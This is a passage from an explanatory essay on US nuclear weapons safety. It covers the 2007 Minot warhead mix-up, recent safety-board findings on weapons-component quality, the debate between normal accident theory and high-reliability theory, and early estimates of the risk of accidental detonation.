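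Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017) reverses the mix-up, reporting that the slides showed the change and the printed schedule showed the old plan. Raaberg clearly states that the slides were out of date, but he contradicts himself about whether the printed schedule for the final week also had the old number.

Armed and inert missiles look the same from the outside, and the rules allowed the base to keep both in one shelter. To tell them apart, a handler shines a flashlight through a small diamond-shaped window in each missile and reads the label inside. The table lists the checks that should have caught the error, based on Raaberg's findings and those of the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), a review by Pentagon advisers led by Larry Welch, a retired Air Force chief of staff.

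| Check | Who should have made it | What they did | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect every missile on opening the shelter | Weapons handlers | Skipped the full inspection | They were used to hitching up the trailer while the inspection was supposedly under way |
| Inspect the missiles again before towing them | Tow driver | Did not look | The team assumed the load was inert |
| Look up the pylon in a database before allowing it to move | Munitions controller | Did not look it up | He said nobody had trained him to do so |
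| Verify the payload at the aircraft | Crew chief | Did not verify it | Unclear, as the inquiries disagree on whether this was required |
| Inspect all 12 missiles before take-off | The bomber's radar navigator | Looked at one missile, on the inert pylon | The navigator said the training covered only a spot check |

The shelter with the armed pylon had been open for about 22 minutes when the team towed the pylon out, but a proper inspection takes about 45 minutes. The sergeant in charge said he had told two colleagues to inspect the pylon, but one of them, who was new to the job, denied this. A member of the team had failed a surprise test of the same inspection two months earlier.

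The handlers also missed two warnings. The inert pylon had a paper "TAC FERRY PACKAGE" sign on each side, and the armed one had no signs. A supervisor in the handling section also telephoned the woman who ran the maintenance bay, and she told him that G2203 had never been through her shop. He could not find the pylon on the first schedule he checked, but the team's leader told him that schedule was the wrong one. A second schedule and the whiteboard both listed G2203, so he let the move go ahead without calling her back as he had promised. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the move.

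The bomber stood at Minot overnight, took off at 8:40 the next morning and landed at Barksdale at 11:23. It then sat there for about nine hours without a special guard. At about 8:30 that evening, more than 35 hours after the pylon had left its shelter, a Barksdale airman shone his flashlight into a missile, as the procedure required, and saw a live warhead.

### Why loss of control was the greater danger

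A nuclear explosion was very unlikely. Raaberg found that the crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, and that the navigator never turned on their power in flight. But a crash could have scattered plutonium, and rescuers would not have known to expect it. In an emergency, the crew could have dropped the missiles to save the aircraft, and would have had less reason to hesitate if they thought the missiles were inert.

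Guards, locked stores and the two-man rule protect a warhead only as long as people know it is a warhead. For a day and a half, these six warheads had only the protection the Air Force gives any parked or flying bomber. If the handlers at Barksdale had taken the same shortcuts as those at Minot, they might have stored the missiles as inert, and nobody would have had an obvious reason to look for the warheads.

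The Air Force's public account played this down. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon, Arlington, Va* (2007), Major General Richard Newton said the weapons were "never unsecured". When reporters asked whether they had been less secure than weapons known to be nuclear, he answered only that they had always been secure. The weapons did stay on Air Force bases and aircraft, but his answer is hard to reconcile with the nine hours at Barksdale.

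### An isolated mistake or a general decline

Newton called the flight an isolated incident involving a limited number of airmen. Raaberg mostly blamed the people who had skipped checks and their immediate supervisors, and considered the procedures sound. The Defense Science Board concluded that the problems had built up over more than a decade. Crews had simplified their work without approval from superiors, and some did not think "verify" meant looking at the missile. Minot had once marked inert pylons with several placards and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 it used only paper signs.

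The Air Force had also dropped a stronger safeguard, which required each crew taking over a bomber's weapons to check the serial numbers and sign for them. It kept this rule for missile warheads, which regularly travel by road to their silos, but ended it for bomber weapons because they moved only within a base, for exercises.

The case for a general decline is stronger, and much of the evidence for it comes from Raaberg. He found that none of the bomber's crew had ever touched a real cruise missile. The instructor pilot was not qualified for nuclear missions, although the order for these flights required that qualification. In exercises over three years, Barksdale's bomb wing had readied about 60 bombers for nuclear missions, when it should have readied almost 200. Carelessness among a few airmen at Minot cannot explain why a navigator from another base also failed to look.

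The checks were also less independent than they seemed, because everyone involved believed the missiles were inert. This was a common-cause failure, like the one at Goldsboro, except that the cause was a mistaken belief. Another inspection of the same kind would have added little protection. A form with serial numbers would have been more useful, because each crew would have had to compare the missiles with a written record.

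Inspectors had not detected the decline. Minot's bomb wing had passed six nuclear safety inspections since 1996 and failed one, in 2003. Welch later told senators that the scope of such inspections had become "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. Commanders had also shifted their attention to other missions. B-52 crews and weapons handlers told Welch's panel that they spent between 5 and 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission. In most headquarters, the most senior person who worked mainly on nuclear weapons was a colonel or a civilian of similar rank, whereas in 1990 it had usually been a general or an admiral.

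### Dismissals and a new command

The Air Force removed the commander of Minot's munitions squadron soon after the flight. In October 2007 it dismissed the commanders of Minot's bomb wing and maintenance group, and of Barksdale's operations group. Minot's wing and maintenance group commanders had held their posts only since June, according to DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, so they can hardly have caused a decline that took years.

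In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates asked for the resignations of the Air Force's civilian head, Michael Wynne, and its chief of staff, General Michael Moseley. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, this was the first time a service had lost both leaders at once. Gates also cited the military's mistaken shipment of nuclear missile parts to Taiwan. In August 2009 the new Air Force Global Strike Command began work, bringing the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles under a single headquarters, as the Strategic Air Command had done until 1992.

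The new command grew out of a review led by James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* argues that the review strayed from fixing the problems behind Minot into promoting nuclear weapons. The objection is reasonable because the most direct remedies, signatures for every handover and separate storage for armed and inert missiles, don't depend on a view about how much nuclear deterrence matters. Welch's panel had recommended both. But the panel had also found that no headquarters above the bomb wings was focused on their nuclear work, and these remedies alone would not have fixed that.

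Three and a half years after the flight, the Defense Science Board reviewed the Air Force's progress. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that the board found improvement but also serious remaining problems. By then the board wanted fewer inspections of nuclear units.

Problems with custody and maintenance continued in 2014. Protesters easily got through the perimeter of Volkel, a Dutch air base with a NATO nuclear weapons depot, according to the National Security Archive. The same year, a crew damaged a Minuteman III missile while troubleshooting it. The accidents at Ellsworth and Damascus had also begun with work on a missile in its silo.

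### Doubts about safety parts

The most serious recent questions concern the factories that make safety parts for the weapons. In April 2024, somebody sent a confidential complaint to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's weapons plants. The complaint had four parts:

- Managers at Sandia had retaliated against employees who raised concerns about safety or quality.
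- The Kansas City plant, which makes 80 percent of the non-nuclear components in American weapons, had weak quality controls.
- Sandia did not properly evaluate parts that departed from their design.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons plants, supervised all this poorly.

The board has no authority over the safety of the weapons themselves, but it could investigate because workers at the Pantex plant in Texas rely on these parts to prevent a nuclear detonation or a release of plutonium when they assemble and dismantle weapons. Many of the parts arrive sealed, so Pantex cannot inspect them and depends on the checks at Kansas City.

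In October 2025, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) reported no immediate concern about whether any specific part could do its job at Pantex, but it found weaknesses that made substandard parts more likely to pass inspection. The board did not examine how the same parts would perform in a crash or fire at a military base.

One weakness was in measurement. The Kansas City plant had permission, without adequate technical justification, to use more than 300 gauges that may not have been accurate enough. For example, if a part must be no more than 10.05 millimetres wide and a gauge can be wrong by 0.03 millimetres, an inspector could accept a part that reads 10.04 but is really 10.07. Separately, prosecutors had charged one of the plant's gauge engineers with fraud in buying gauges.

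Another weakness was in how Sandia approved exceptions. When a part does not match its design, Sandia's engineers can authorize its use if their analysis shows that the difference is harmless. The board found parts with several such differences, often approved separately, and no formal and timely check of their combined effect. A slightly thick pin and a slightly narrow hole may each be harmless alone, for example, but the pin may jam in that hole. Some approvals also relied heavily on the part passing its usual tests. The board warned that this could erode safety margins, since a part can pass with less margin than its designers intended.

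Investigators interviewed about forty current and former employees of the government and its contractors. Several people at Sandia said managers had retaliated against them for raising concerns, or that they feared retaliation. They described losing duties, receiving poor performance reviews and being left out of important meetings. The board cautioned that its interviewees might not be typical of their organizations, and its public summary does not establish what happened in any individual case.

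Even so, the accounts are worrying, because few people have both the security clearance and the knowledge to recognize a faulty part. In the 1970s and 1980s, Sandia's engineers struggled to get officials in Washington to act on their warnings about older weapons. If these accounts are right, some warnings may no longer get past managers at Sandia.

The board suggested 19 improvements and marked five as priorities. Its full report is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which parts or weapons it concerned. Some of the complaints resembled the findings of earlier reviews in 2010 and 2020, which suggests that the problems were not new.

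### The board loses members and access

The board asked the Energy Department to respond within 180 days. The NNSA had cooperated with the investigation, but the department missed the deadline of 15 April 2026 and had still not replied in July. In a report to Congress in May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) said that it had given the board more than 3,000 documents and completed responses to 13 of its formal requests in the previous fiscal year. That year ended before the board published its findings, so the figures do not cover how the department dealt with them.

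By then the board had little power to insist. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that it had been down to two of its five members since January 2025. It also reports that the acting chairman's term ended on 18 October, the day after he signed the letter about the investigation, leaving only Patricia Lee. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says* (2026) instead dates his departure to early 2026. A staff of about 120 still inspects the plants.

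Without a quorum, the board cannot issue formal recommendations, which the energy secretary must by law accept or reject, normally within 45 days. The law does not require the secretary to accept or reject the 19 suggested improvements.

In July 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that its difficulties in getting information were the worst in its history. Over six months, the Energy Department had explicitly refused eight requests. It had also withdrawn access the board's staff had long had, including to a regular call on which the NNSA discusses safety problems with its plants. Officials said that some meetings and documents were internal or dealt with facilities outside the board's authority.

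Some of the material may well have fallen outside the board's authority, and an oversight agency has an interest in defining its role broadly. But the law requires the department to give the board prompt access to whatever the board considers necessary for its work. The department's position is weakest on the board's review of the electrical testers that Pantex uses on nuclear weapons. A faulty tester could send stray current into a weapon, and the testers also confirm that some of the weapon's safety parts work. In March 2026 the NNSA stopped supporting the review while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction, although Pantex is one of the plants the board oversees.

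### Fewer weapons and fewer flights

The Department of Defense has added no accident to its official list since the Damascus explosion in 1980. This is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because the list dates from 1981 and the Minot flight would not have qualified for it. Changes in how the military keeps its weapons are better evidence.

The Air Force stopped flying nuclear weapons on airborne alert in 1968 and took its bombers off daily ground alert in September 1991. Ending ground alert removed the hazard behind the fire at Grand Forks, where a loaded bomber burned during an engine-start drill. The United States had more than 9,000 deployed strategic warheads in the late 1980s and planned to have no more than 2,200 by 2012, according to the Defense Science Board. Attack submarines no longer routinely carry nuclear weapons.

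On 15 June 2026, a B-52 crashed after take-off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, killing all eight people aboard (Stassis, 2026, *8 people killed in B-52 bomber crash at California base, officials confirm*). In the 1960s, a B-52 that crashed might well have been carrying hydrogen bombs. If the Air Force still moves bombers' nuclear weapons only within its bases, as it did in 2008, a crash in flight should not involve one. But this general practice does not establish what was aboard this aircraft, and six warheads were flown to Louisiana in 2007 even though the same practice was in place.

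With fewer weapons and no routine nuclear flights, a flawed safety part is much less likely to be in a crash or fire than it was in 1965. This reduction in risk does not depend on how carefully people make gauges or read checklists, but it does not protect workers at Pantex, who still have to open the weapons and connect testers to them. The safety board told Congress that production at the weapons plants is increasing considerably while the board's own access is shrinking.

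## Were the accidents inevitable? Two theories of organizations

The accidents with American and Soviet nuclear weapons had ordinary causes, such as a fuel leak or an out-of-date list of pylon numbers, and fixing one cause did little to prevent the next accident. Since the 1980s, social scientists have argued about whether better-run organizations could have stopped the accidents from recurring. Some hold that certain technologies will produce serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Others have studied how some organizations run dangerous technologies for years with very few accidents.

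### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In *Accidents, Normal*, he traces the meltdown to four failures. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but the combination produced instrument readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators made matters worse by following their training, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

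Perrow thought that two properties of the plant had made this possible. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or quickly understand. It tends to arise where parts sit close together, where one component serves several functions, and where people have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a failure only holds up the next step.

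A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay, and when something fails, operators can use only the spare parts and substitutes that its designers provided. In a loosely coupled system, people have time to stop, change the order of the work or improvise.

A system can have one property without the other. A failing dam is tightly coupled, because operators can't hold back the water while they decide what to do, but the failure is easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Perrow arranged technologies and institutions on a grid according to these two properties, which also determine what kind of management each system needs.

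| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways. Central control works best | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, military early warning, aircraft. Needs central and local control at once |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices. Either kind of control works | Universities, research firms. Local control works best |

A tightly coupled system needs central control because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system. A complex system needs local control because only the operators near the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults, and they must be free to act on what they find. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organization to do both, which leaves systems in the upper right of the grid without a fully suitable form of management.

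In such a system, two or more failures will eventually combine in a way nobody expected, and the effects will spread before anyone understands them. Perrow calls this a system accident or a normal accident. He calls such accidents "normal" because the possibility is built into the system, and he accepts that they may be rare. Component-failure accidents, in which a part breaks or someone makes a plain mistake, are far more common, and he thinks they are preventable. He recommends abandoning or shrinking systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, or redesigning them to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

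### Organizations that rarely fail

High-reliability theory began at the University of California, Berkeley, a few years later. Its founders were Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine attack pilot, Gene Rochlin, who had trained as a physicist, and Karlene Roberts, who studied behavior in organizations. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. The founders had noticed that some hazardous organizations were doing much better than Perrow's theory would suggest.

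Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, writes that the project's researchers chose to study the American air traffic control system, the electricity operations of a California utility, and two aircraft carriers in peacetime. They later added the utility's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. The carrier research took three years. Team members went to sea for five to ten days at a time, spread out around the ship and learned some of the jobs themselves.

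They reported several habits that these organizations had in common:

- Leaders treated safety as a goal as important as performance, and the staff agreed with them.
- People and equipment backed one another up. On a carrier, at least three people controlled the setting of the cable gear that stops a landing aircraft, and an officer watched over them.
- Operators had authority to act on the spot. Even the most junior sailor could call off a landing.
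- Staff trained constantly and studied their own mistakes and near misses.

The theory also includes an answer to Perrow's dilemma about control. If an organization trains its people intensively and gives them a shared culture, operators can make decisions locally and still respond as their superiors would want. Weick and his colleagues later described this culture as one in which people think constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations and defer to whoever knows most about the problem.

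The researchers applied the term "high-reliability organization" only to the few dangerous organizations in which society tolerates no failure at all, and they never counted the American space agency, NASA, among them. Rochlin disliked the label and would have preferred "reliability-seeking", because "high reliability" sounded like a fixed standard that an organization had already met.

### What Sagan added

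The two groups had been working separately when Sagan used American nuclear weapons to test their theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety*. He examined the Cuban missile crisis, the missile warning system, the Thule flights and the 1973 nuclear alert.

The choice of case favored high-reliability theory. The Strategic Air Command had generous budgets, selected and disciplined personnel, and bases cut off from civilian life. Its leaders had strong reasons to fear an accident. If training and discipline could make any dangerous technology safe, they should have done so here. Evidence of repeated serious trouble would therefore count against the theory much more than the same evidence from a badly run chemical plant.

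Sagan found that trouble and changed Perrow's theory to explain it. Perrow had written mainly about the structure of technical systems. According to Perrow, Sagan gave more weight to two features of organizations. One was people's limited ability to understand what is going on in an uncertain, crowded environment where staff keep changing. The other was conflicting interests. The units that ran the nuclear forces had their own missions, budgets and reputations to protect, and they often put these ahead of safety.

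These interests also affected what organizations learned. An officer who reports a near miss may be blaming himself or his unit, and a commander who admits a fault may lose a mission. Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders cannot check the official account. Perrow adds that investigations tend to blame the operators first, which lets the organization train operators better and leave everything else alone. The Air Force followed this pattern in its inquiry into the Minot flight, blaming mainly the handlers and their immediate supervisors and considering the procedures sound.

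Sagan summarized the disagreement in a table of rival claims, which Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for the United Nations disarmament research institute, reproduces. The main ones are these, in simpler words:

| Question | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Can good management prevent serious accidents? | Yes | Not in complex, tightly coupled systems |
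| How important is safety to the organization? | It comes first | It competes with other goals |
| What does redundancy do? | It makes a reliable system out of unreliable parts | It adds complexity, hides faults and encourages risk-taking |
| Can training prepare people for an accident? | Yes, with constant practice and simulation | Not for one that nobody has imagined or that is politically awkward to rehearse |
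| Do organizations learn from accidents? | Yes, by trial and error | Often not, because of denial, faulty reporting and rewritten history |

### Six cases against the predictions

Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, counts an accident as normal only if everyone tried hard to be safe, two or more failures interacted unexpectedly, and tight coupling let the damage spread. An accident that resulted from a known but neglected hazard does not qualify. The next table applies this distinction to the accidents already described, along with two of the points on which the theories disagree.

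| Case | Unforeseen interaction | Known hazard ignored | Backup that failed or harmed | Learning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 | Yes, between the aircraft's break-up and the bombs' arming systems | In part. A better switch had approval but was not yet fitted | Yes. The safing pins came out, though the arm/safe switch held | Quick for the bomb, slow for airborne alert |
| Palomares, 1966 | No | Yes. Officials had known since 1958 that a crash could scatter plutonium | No | Partial. Fewer flights, but they continued |
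| Thule, 1968 | Yes, in the cabin fire and in the risk to the radar | Yes. McNamara had proposed ending the flights in 1966 | Yes. The bomber backed up the radar but could have caused a false warning | Quick. The weapons came off alert aircraft the next day |
| Grand Forks and Damascus, 1980 | No | Yes. Sandia had been warning about older weapons since 1974 | No | Slow. One suspect missile stayed on alert until 1990 |
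| Submarine K-219, 1986 | Little sign of one | Probably. Another missile tube had leaked earlier | Unknown | Unknown |
| Minot, 2007 | No | Yes. A handler had failed the same inspection two months before | Yes. Five checks failed together | Substantial, though problems continued |

High-reliability theory fits the record poorly on priorities, because leaders put other goals ahead of safety. Commanders kept bombers flying with weapons aboard to keep them ready, and officials postponed repairs because they wanted new weapons. Borrie adds that the United States kept the Titan II, the missile that exploded at Damascus, in service longer than was safe because it was a useful bargaining chip in arms control talks with the Soviet Union.

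The evidence supports the theory better on local initiative. A firefighter climbed into a burning bomber at Grand Forks and shut off the fuel, and an airman at Barksdale looked inside a missile and found the warhead that everyone before him had missed. But the Minot handlers also used their own judgment when they simplified the inspections. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this kind of drift the "normalization of deviance," in which people get away with a shortcut so often that they stop seeing it as one. Bourrier asks how anyone can tell good local adjustments from bad ones. The Minot shortcuts would have been hard to recognize as dangerous beforehand, since they had apparently caused no harm until somebody copied the wrong pylon number.

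The evidence on redundancy mostly favors Perrow and Sagan. Suppose each of five checks misses a live warhead one time in ten. If they fail independently, all five will miss it one time in 100,000. Now suppose that one time in 100, everyone believes the missiles are inert and nobody looks properly. The chance that all five checks fail is then about one in 100, and a sixth check would hardly change it. Redundancy works when the backups are different enough. At Goldsboro, for example, the arm/safe switch stayed at "safe" even though the break-up of the aircraft had pulled out the pins.

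The military's record of learning from accidents is mixed. The Air Force fitted a better switch to the Mark 39 after Goldsboro, and the official list has no accidents for more than twelve years after 1968. That is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic version of Sagan's claim. However, the most helpful changes followed accidents that the military could not hide from its allies. Warnings that stayed inside the government, such as those about the older bombs, had much less effect. Sandia's leading safety engineers had never seen the Pentagon's list of about 1,000 mishaps.

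### Which accidents were "normal"

None of the six cases fully meets Perrow's strict test. Thule comes closest. Extra cabin heat and cushions over a vent were each harmless alone, but together they started a fire that gave the crew little time to act. The danger to the radar was a clearer example of an unforeseen interaction, though it remained only a possibility. Thule still falls short of the test because another crash was not a surprise. Officials had already debated the hazards of the flights for two years after Palomares, even though the fire itself was unexpected.

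Goldsboro partly fits the theory. No planner seems to have expected that an aircraft breaking up would pull the bombs' safing pins much as a crew member would, and nobody could intervene once the bombs were falling. But the accident started with a single structural failure, in the wing, and most of the parts that brought Weapon 1 close to exploding had not failed. Sandia had also designed the remedy a year earlier, so at least some engineers understood the bomb's weakness.

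Ordinary negligence best explains Minot. The procedures would have worked if people had followed them. The system also wasn't tightly coupled, since the missiles were out of their shelter for more than 35 hours and anyone who looked could have stopped the process. Negligence probably explains K-219 too, because the navy had already welded one leaking missile tube shut and seawater was an obvious hazard on a submarine. Without an official investigation, however, it is impossible to be sure.

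The coupling at Damascus was certainly tight, because a punctured tank could destroy the whole missile and the men on the spot had few ways to stop it. But the chain of events was fairly easy to follow, and it began with a dropped tool, a very foreseeable maintenance accident. The engine fire at Grand Forks was also a simple failure. The men who dropped the socket or started the engines were not seriously negligent, but officials in Washington had known about the problems with the older weapons for years and neglected them.

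The Palomares accident is hard to call either unforeseeable or careless. Planners knew that mid-air refueling was dangerous and that a crash could scatter plutonium, and they accepted the risk to keep bombers on airborne alert.

Perrow's original theory therefore explains only a small part of the record. Sagan's version explains much more, because conflicting interests help account for the Air Force's conduct in the 1970s. According to Borrie, the Air Force resisted safety measures proposed by Sandia's scientists because it wanted to spend its budget on new weapons. But Sagan's version also weakens the claim that accidents were inevitable, since anyone who knew of a hazard and chose not to deal with it could have chosen otherwise. Sagan's defenders can answer that large organizations will always contain such conflicts, so some known hazards will always go unrepaired. That is plausible as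 a general rule, but it doesn't show that any particular hazard had to remain. In 1990, for example, Defense Secretary Cheney took the suspect missile off alert bombers within weeks of a newspaper report.

### Do the theories compete?

La Porte answered Sagan in a 1994 article, "A Strawman Speaks Up". He denied that his group's work competed with Perrow's and presented it as a continuation. Perrow did not accept this in his reply in the same journal. Bourrier (2011) notes in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* that at least two later scholars, Jos Rijpma and William Bain, also judged the theories complementary.

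La Porte was right that his group had described a few organizations with unusually good records and had not promised that copying them would make others safe. Perrow conceded that most accidents are preventable. One can consistently believe that good management reduces accidents but cannot eliminate them in a system like a nuclear plant.

But the two theories still differ on whether a manager should add another independent check and whether an organization can be trusted to learn from its own reports. Sagan was right to treat these as questions that evidence could settle.

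The two camps also gathered their evidence in ways that favored their conclusions. The Berkeley group picked organizations with good records and observed them on normal days. Perrow accused its members of getting too close to the people they studied. Perrow and Sagan worked mostly from documents written after something had gone wrong. Perrow himself complains that in accident investigations, nobody examines the plants that had the same conditions but no accident. A fair test would compare similar organizations with good and bad records, and neither side did that for nuclear weapons.

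### Can the theory fail?

Critics have charged that no evidence could refute normal accident theory. An accident confirms the theory, and a believer can say that it is only a matter of time if none has happened. Perrow gave no accident rate that would let anyone judge how long a period without accidents would count against the theory.

Perrow's method of building the grid has a second problem. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, quote a footnote in which he concedes that he may have judged some systems' complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If so, that would help explain why the accident-prone systems are in the upper right corner. He reasoned similarly when the feared "Y2K" computer failures stayed isolated, concluding that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.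 That may well be true, but he inferred the coupling from the outcome.

The charge is fair against the claim that accidents are inevitable, but the theory also makes predictions that researchers can check. They can measure the complexity and coupling of plants in advance and see which plants have more accidents. Perrow cites a 1999 study of oil and chemical plants, by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, that did this and supported his theory. The theory also implies that loosening the coupling should make a technology safer. Taking nuclear weapons off aircraft in flight loosened the coupling, because a fuel leak or a cabin fire could no longer lead to a bomb hitting the ground. The long gap in the official list after 1968 is consistent with this prediction, but also with the view that the military had learned from its accidents.

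A narrower objection is that hardly any accident meets Perrow's definition. He excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and Fukushima, which he blames on management failures. According to Bourrier, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins went further and argued that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident. If most disasters come from ignored warnings, a theory of unforeseeable ones has limited practical use. The six weapons cases support Hopkins more than Perrow, but they are too few to show that normal accidents never happen, since such accidents would be rare even if Perrow were right.

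### Reliability is not safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that both camps confuse reliability, which means that a component does what its specification requires, with safety, which means that a system avoids unacceptable losses. Leveson and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed even though every part worked correctly. Its legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded, which was normal and expected. The software treated the signal as a sign of landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still descending.

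In Weapon 1 at Goldsboro, the generator, batteries, timer and parachute all worked, which brought the bomb closer to exploding. Making them more reliable would have made the accident more dangerous. Leveson's account fits this case better than Perrow's, which starts from failures.

She also disputes that redundancy is the main way to make a dangerous system safer. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call it one of the least effective and most expensive ways. They would rather remove the hazard, use a less hazardous material, simplify the design or separate its parts. Several of the best nuclear safety measures are of this kind, and none of them depends on predicting how an accident will start. Insensitive high explosive replaced a more dangerous material, early bombs with removable cores kept the essential parts apart, and the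 Soviets stored whole warheads away from aircraft.

Leveson and her colleagues are just as critical of high-reliability theory. Air traffic control is safe, they argue, because its designers made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors and leaving wide gaps between aircraft. Peacetime aircraft carriers can usually delay a landing in bad weather. In these organizations, safety is nearly the main purpose of the work, and the staff know almost everything about the technology. Nuclear bombers on alert met neither condition, because they existed to be ready for war and Sandia was still discovering in the 1970s how their bombs behaved in a fire.

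They also explain why the junior sailor's authority on a carrier is safe. He can use it only to call off a landing, and when few other aircraft are around, calling it off almost always leaves everyone safer. A rule that any doubt stops the move would have been useful at Minot, where a supervisor let the move go ahead with a question about the pylon unanswered. He would not have needed to know who was right to stop it.

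This critique's weak point is that engineers can choose looser coupling only if the customer accepts it. The Strategic Air Command wanted complete weapons that crews could use within minutes, which ruled out separate cores. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that deciding how much risk to accept for other goals is not a purely technical matter. Perrow's pessimism was largely about who makes that decision, and better engineering methods do not change who makes it.

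### Does the absence of an explosion favor high reliability?

Leveson and colleagues also use the safety record against Perrow. He placed nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents, yet none has detonated accidentally in more than sixty years. Defenders of high-reliability theory can make the same argument. It deserves to be taken seriously because thousands of people handled these weapons every day, and aircraft carrying them crashed and burned, without an accidental nuclear explosion.

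Whether the Strategic Air Command was highly reliable depends on what counts as a failure. Roberts proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. The command flew twelve airborne alert flights a day from January 1961 to January 1966, about 22,000 in all, and none led to a nuclear explosion. It was highly reliable by that measure. If failure means losing an aircraft with hydrogen bombs aboard, the same flights include failures at Goldsboro and Palomares. Dulac and colleagues object that it is difficult to think of an organization that would fail Roberts's test, and that a proper comparison would use accident rates.

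Perrow also replies that a catastrophe needs several conditions at once, so a dangerous system can run for decades without one. After a gas leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, the US government counted 17 releases in America over 20 years that could have been as deadly. They were not, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses happened to be favorable. The wind also kept the flames away from the weapons at Grand Forks.

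Near misses do not settle the question either. A Hudson Institute paper on false alarms cites what Sagan called "the catch 22 of close calls". A narrowly averted disaster can be evidence that the safeguards work or that they almost failed. Goldsboro was evidence of both. Neither theory resolves the statistical question of how much a record without explosions should lower estimates of the risk.

Sagan judged the people involved more kindly than his theory might suggest. In a passage quoted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he writes that the military performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected", and that its problems did not come from incompetence. In his view, political leaders had asked the military to solve the "always/never" problem completely, which was impossible. He concluded that anyone who claims nuclear weapons can be managed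 safely forever should have to prove it. The Drell panel had already proposed a similar burden of proof for disputes about the safety of individual weapons.

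## What the absence of a nuclear explosion shows about the risk

No American nuclear weapon has produced a nuclear yield by accident. Officials cited that fact as evidence of safety as early as 1958, and engineers soon quantified the risk. How well the record supports the officials' claim and the engineers' estimates depends on how many of the accidents could have ended in a nuclear explosion.

### Estimates from the 1950s

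On 14 February 1958, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission announced that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion was "so remote as to be negligible". According to a newspaper story, *Report On Dangers Of Nuclear Weapon Mishap*, they argued that the government had been moving nuclear weapons for 12 years and that none of the few accidents had caused a nuclear explosion.

The official list now has 12 accidents up to that date. In 11 of them no weapon had its core installed, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. The exception was a B-47 that burned on a runway, probably in Morocco, two weeks before the announcement. The agencies were using the record of bombs without cores as evidence that the arsenal was safe, even though sealed-pit weapons were replacing those bombs.

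An officer told President Eisenhower in August 1958 that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero" for a weapon "with proper safety controls", according to the text published by the National Security Archive. His estimate left out the most worrying cases, in which somebody had neglected a control or a crash had disabled it.

Military analysts had already noticed a similar gap. In the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), they objected that the official odds covered only the random failure of components, which was "small compared to other factors such as human error". They assumed that human error would cause ten times as many accidental detonations as faulty components, but admitted that this was an educated guess. They were too confident about fire, believing that a fuse that melted before the heat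 could activate the batteries would make a weapon essentially safe. Sandia's later tests on burned circuit boards showed that fires were much less predictable.

The analysts also tried to decide how much risk the country should accept. They borrowed from a 1955 Army study, which reasoned that the United States had survived fifty years of floods, earthquakes and other catastrophes and could survive nuclear accidents of similar size at a similar rate. They set the peacetime limits at about a tenth of that rate, from one explosion in 100,000 years for weapons above ten megatons to one in 20 years for those below a kiloton. At one explosion in 20 years, the standard formula for rare, independent events gives a 61 percent chance of a decade without one. The analysts thought that chance too low and proposed a stricter limit for the smallest weapons.

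The Stanford engineer Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, calculated that the limit for the largest bombs implied 50 million deaths from one explosion, and suspected sloppy work. He assumed that the peacetime limits equalled the disaster rate, but they were about a tenth of it, so his method gives five million deaths, which is high but not absurd.

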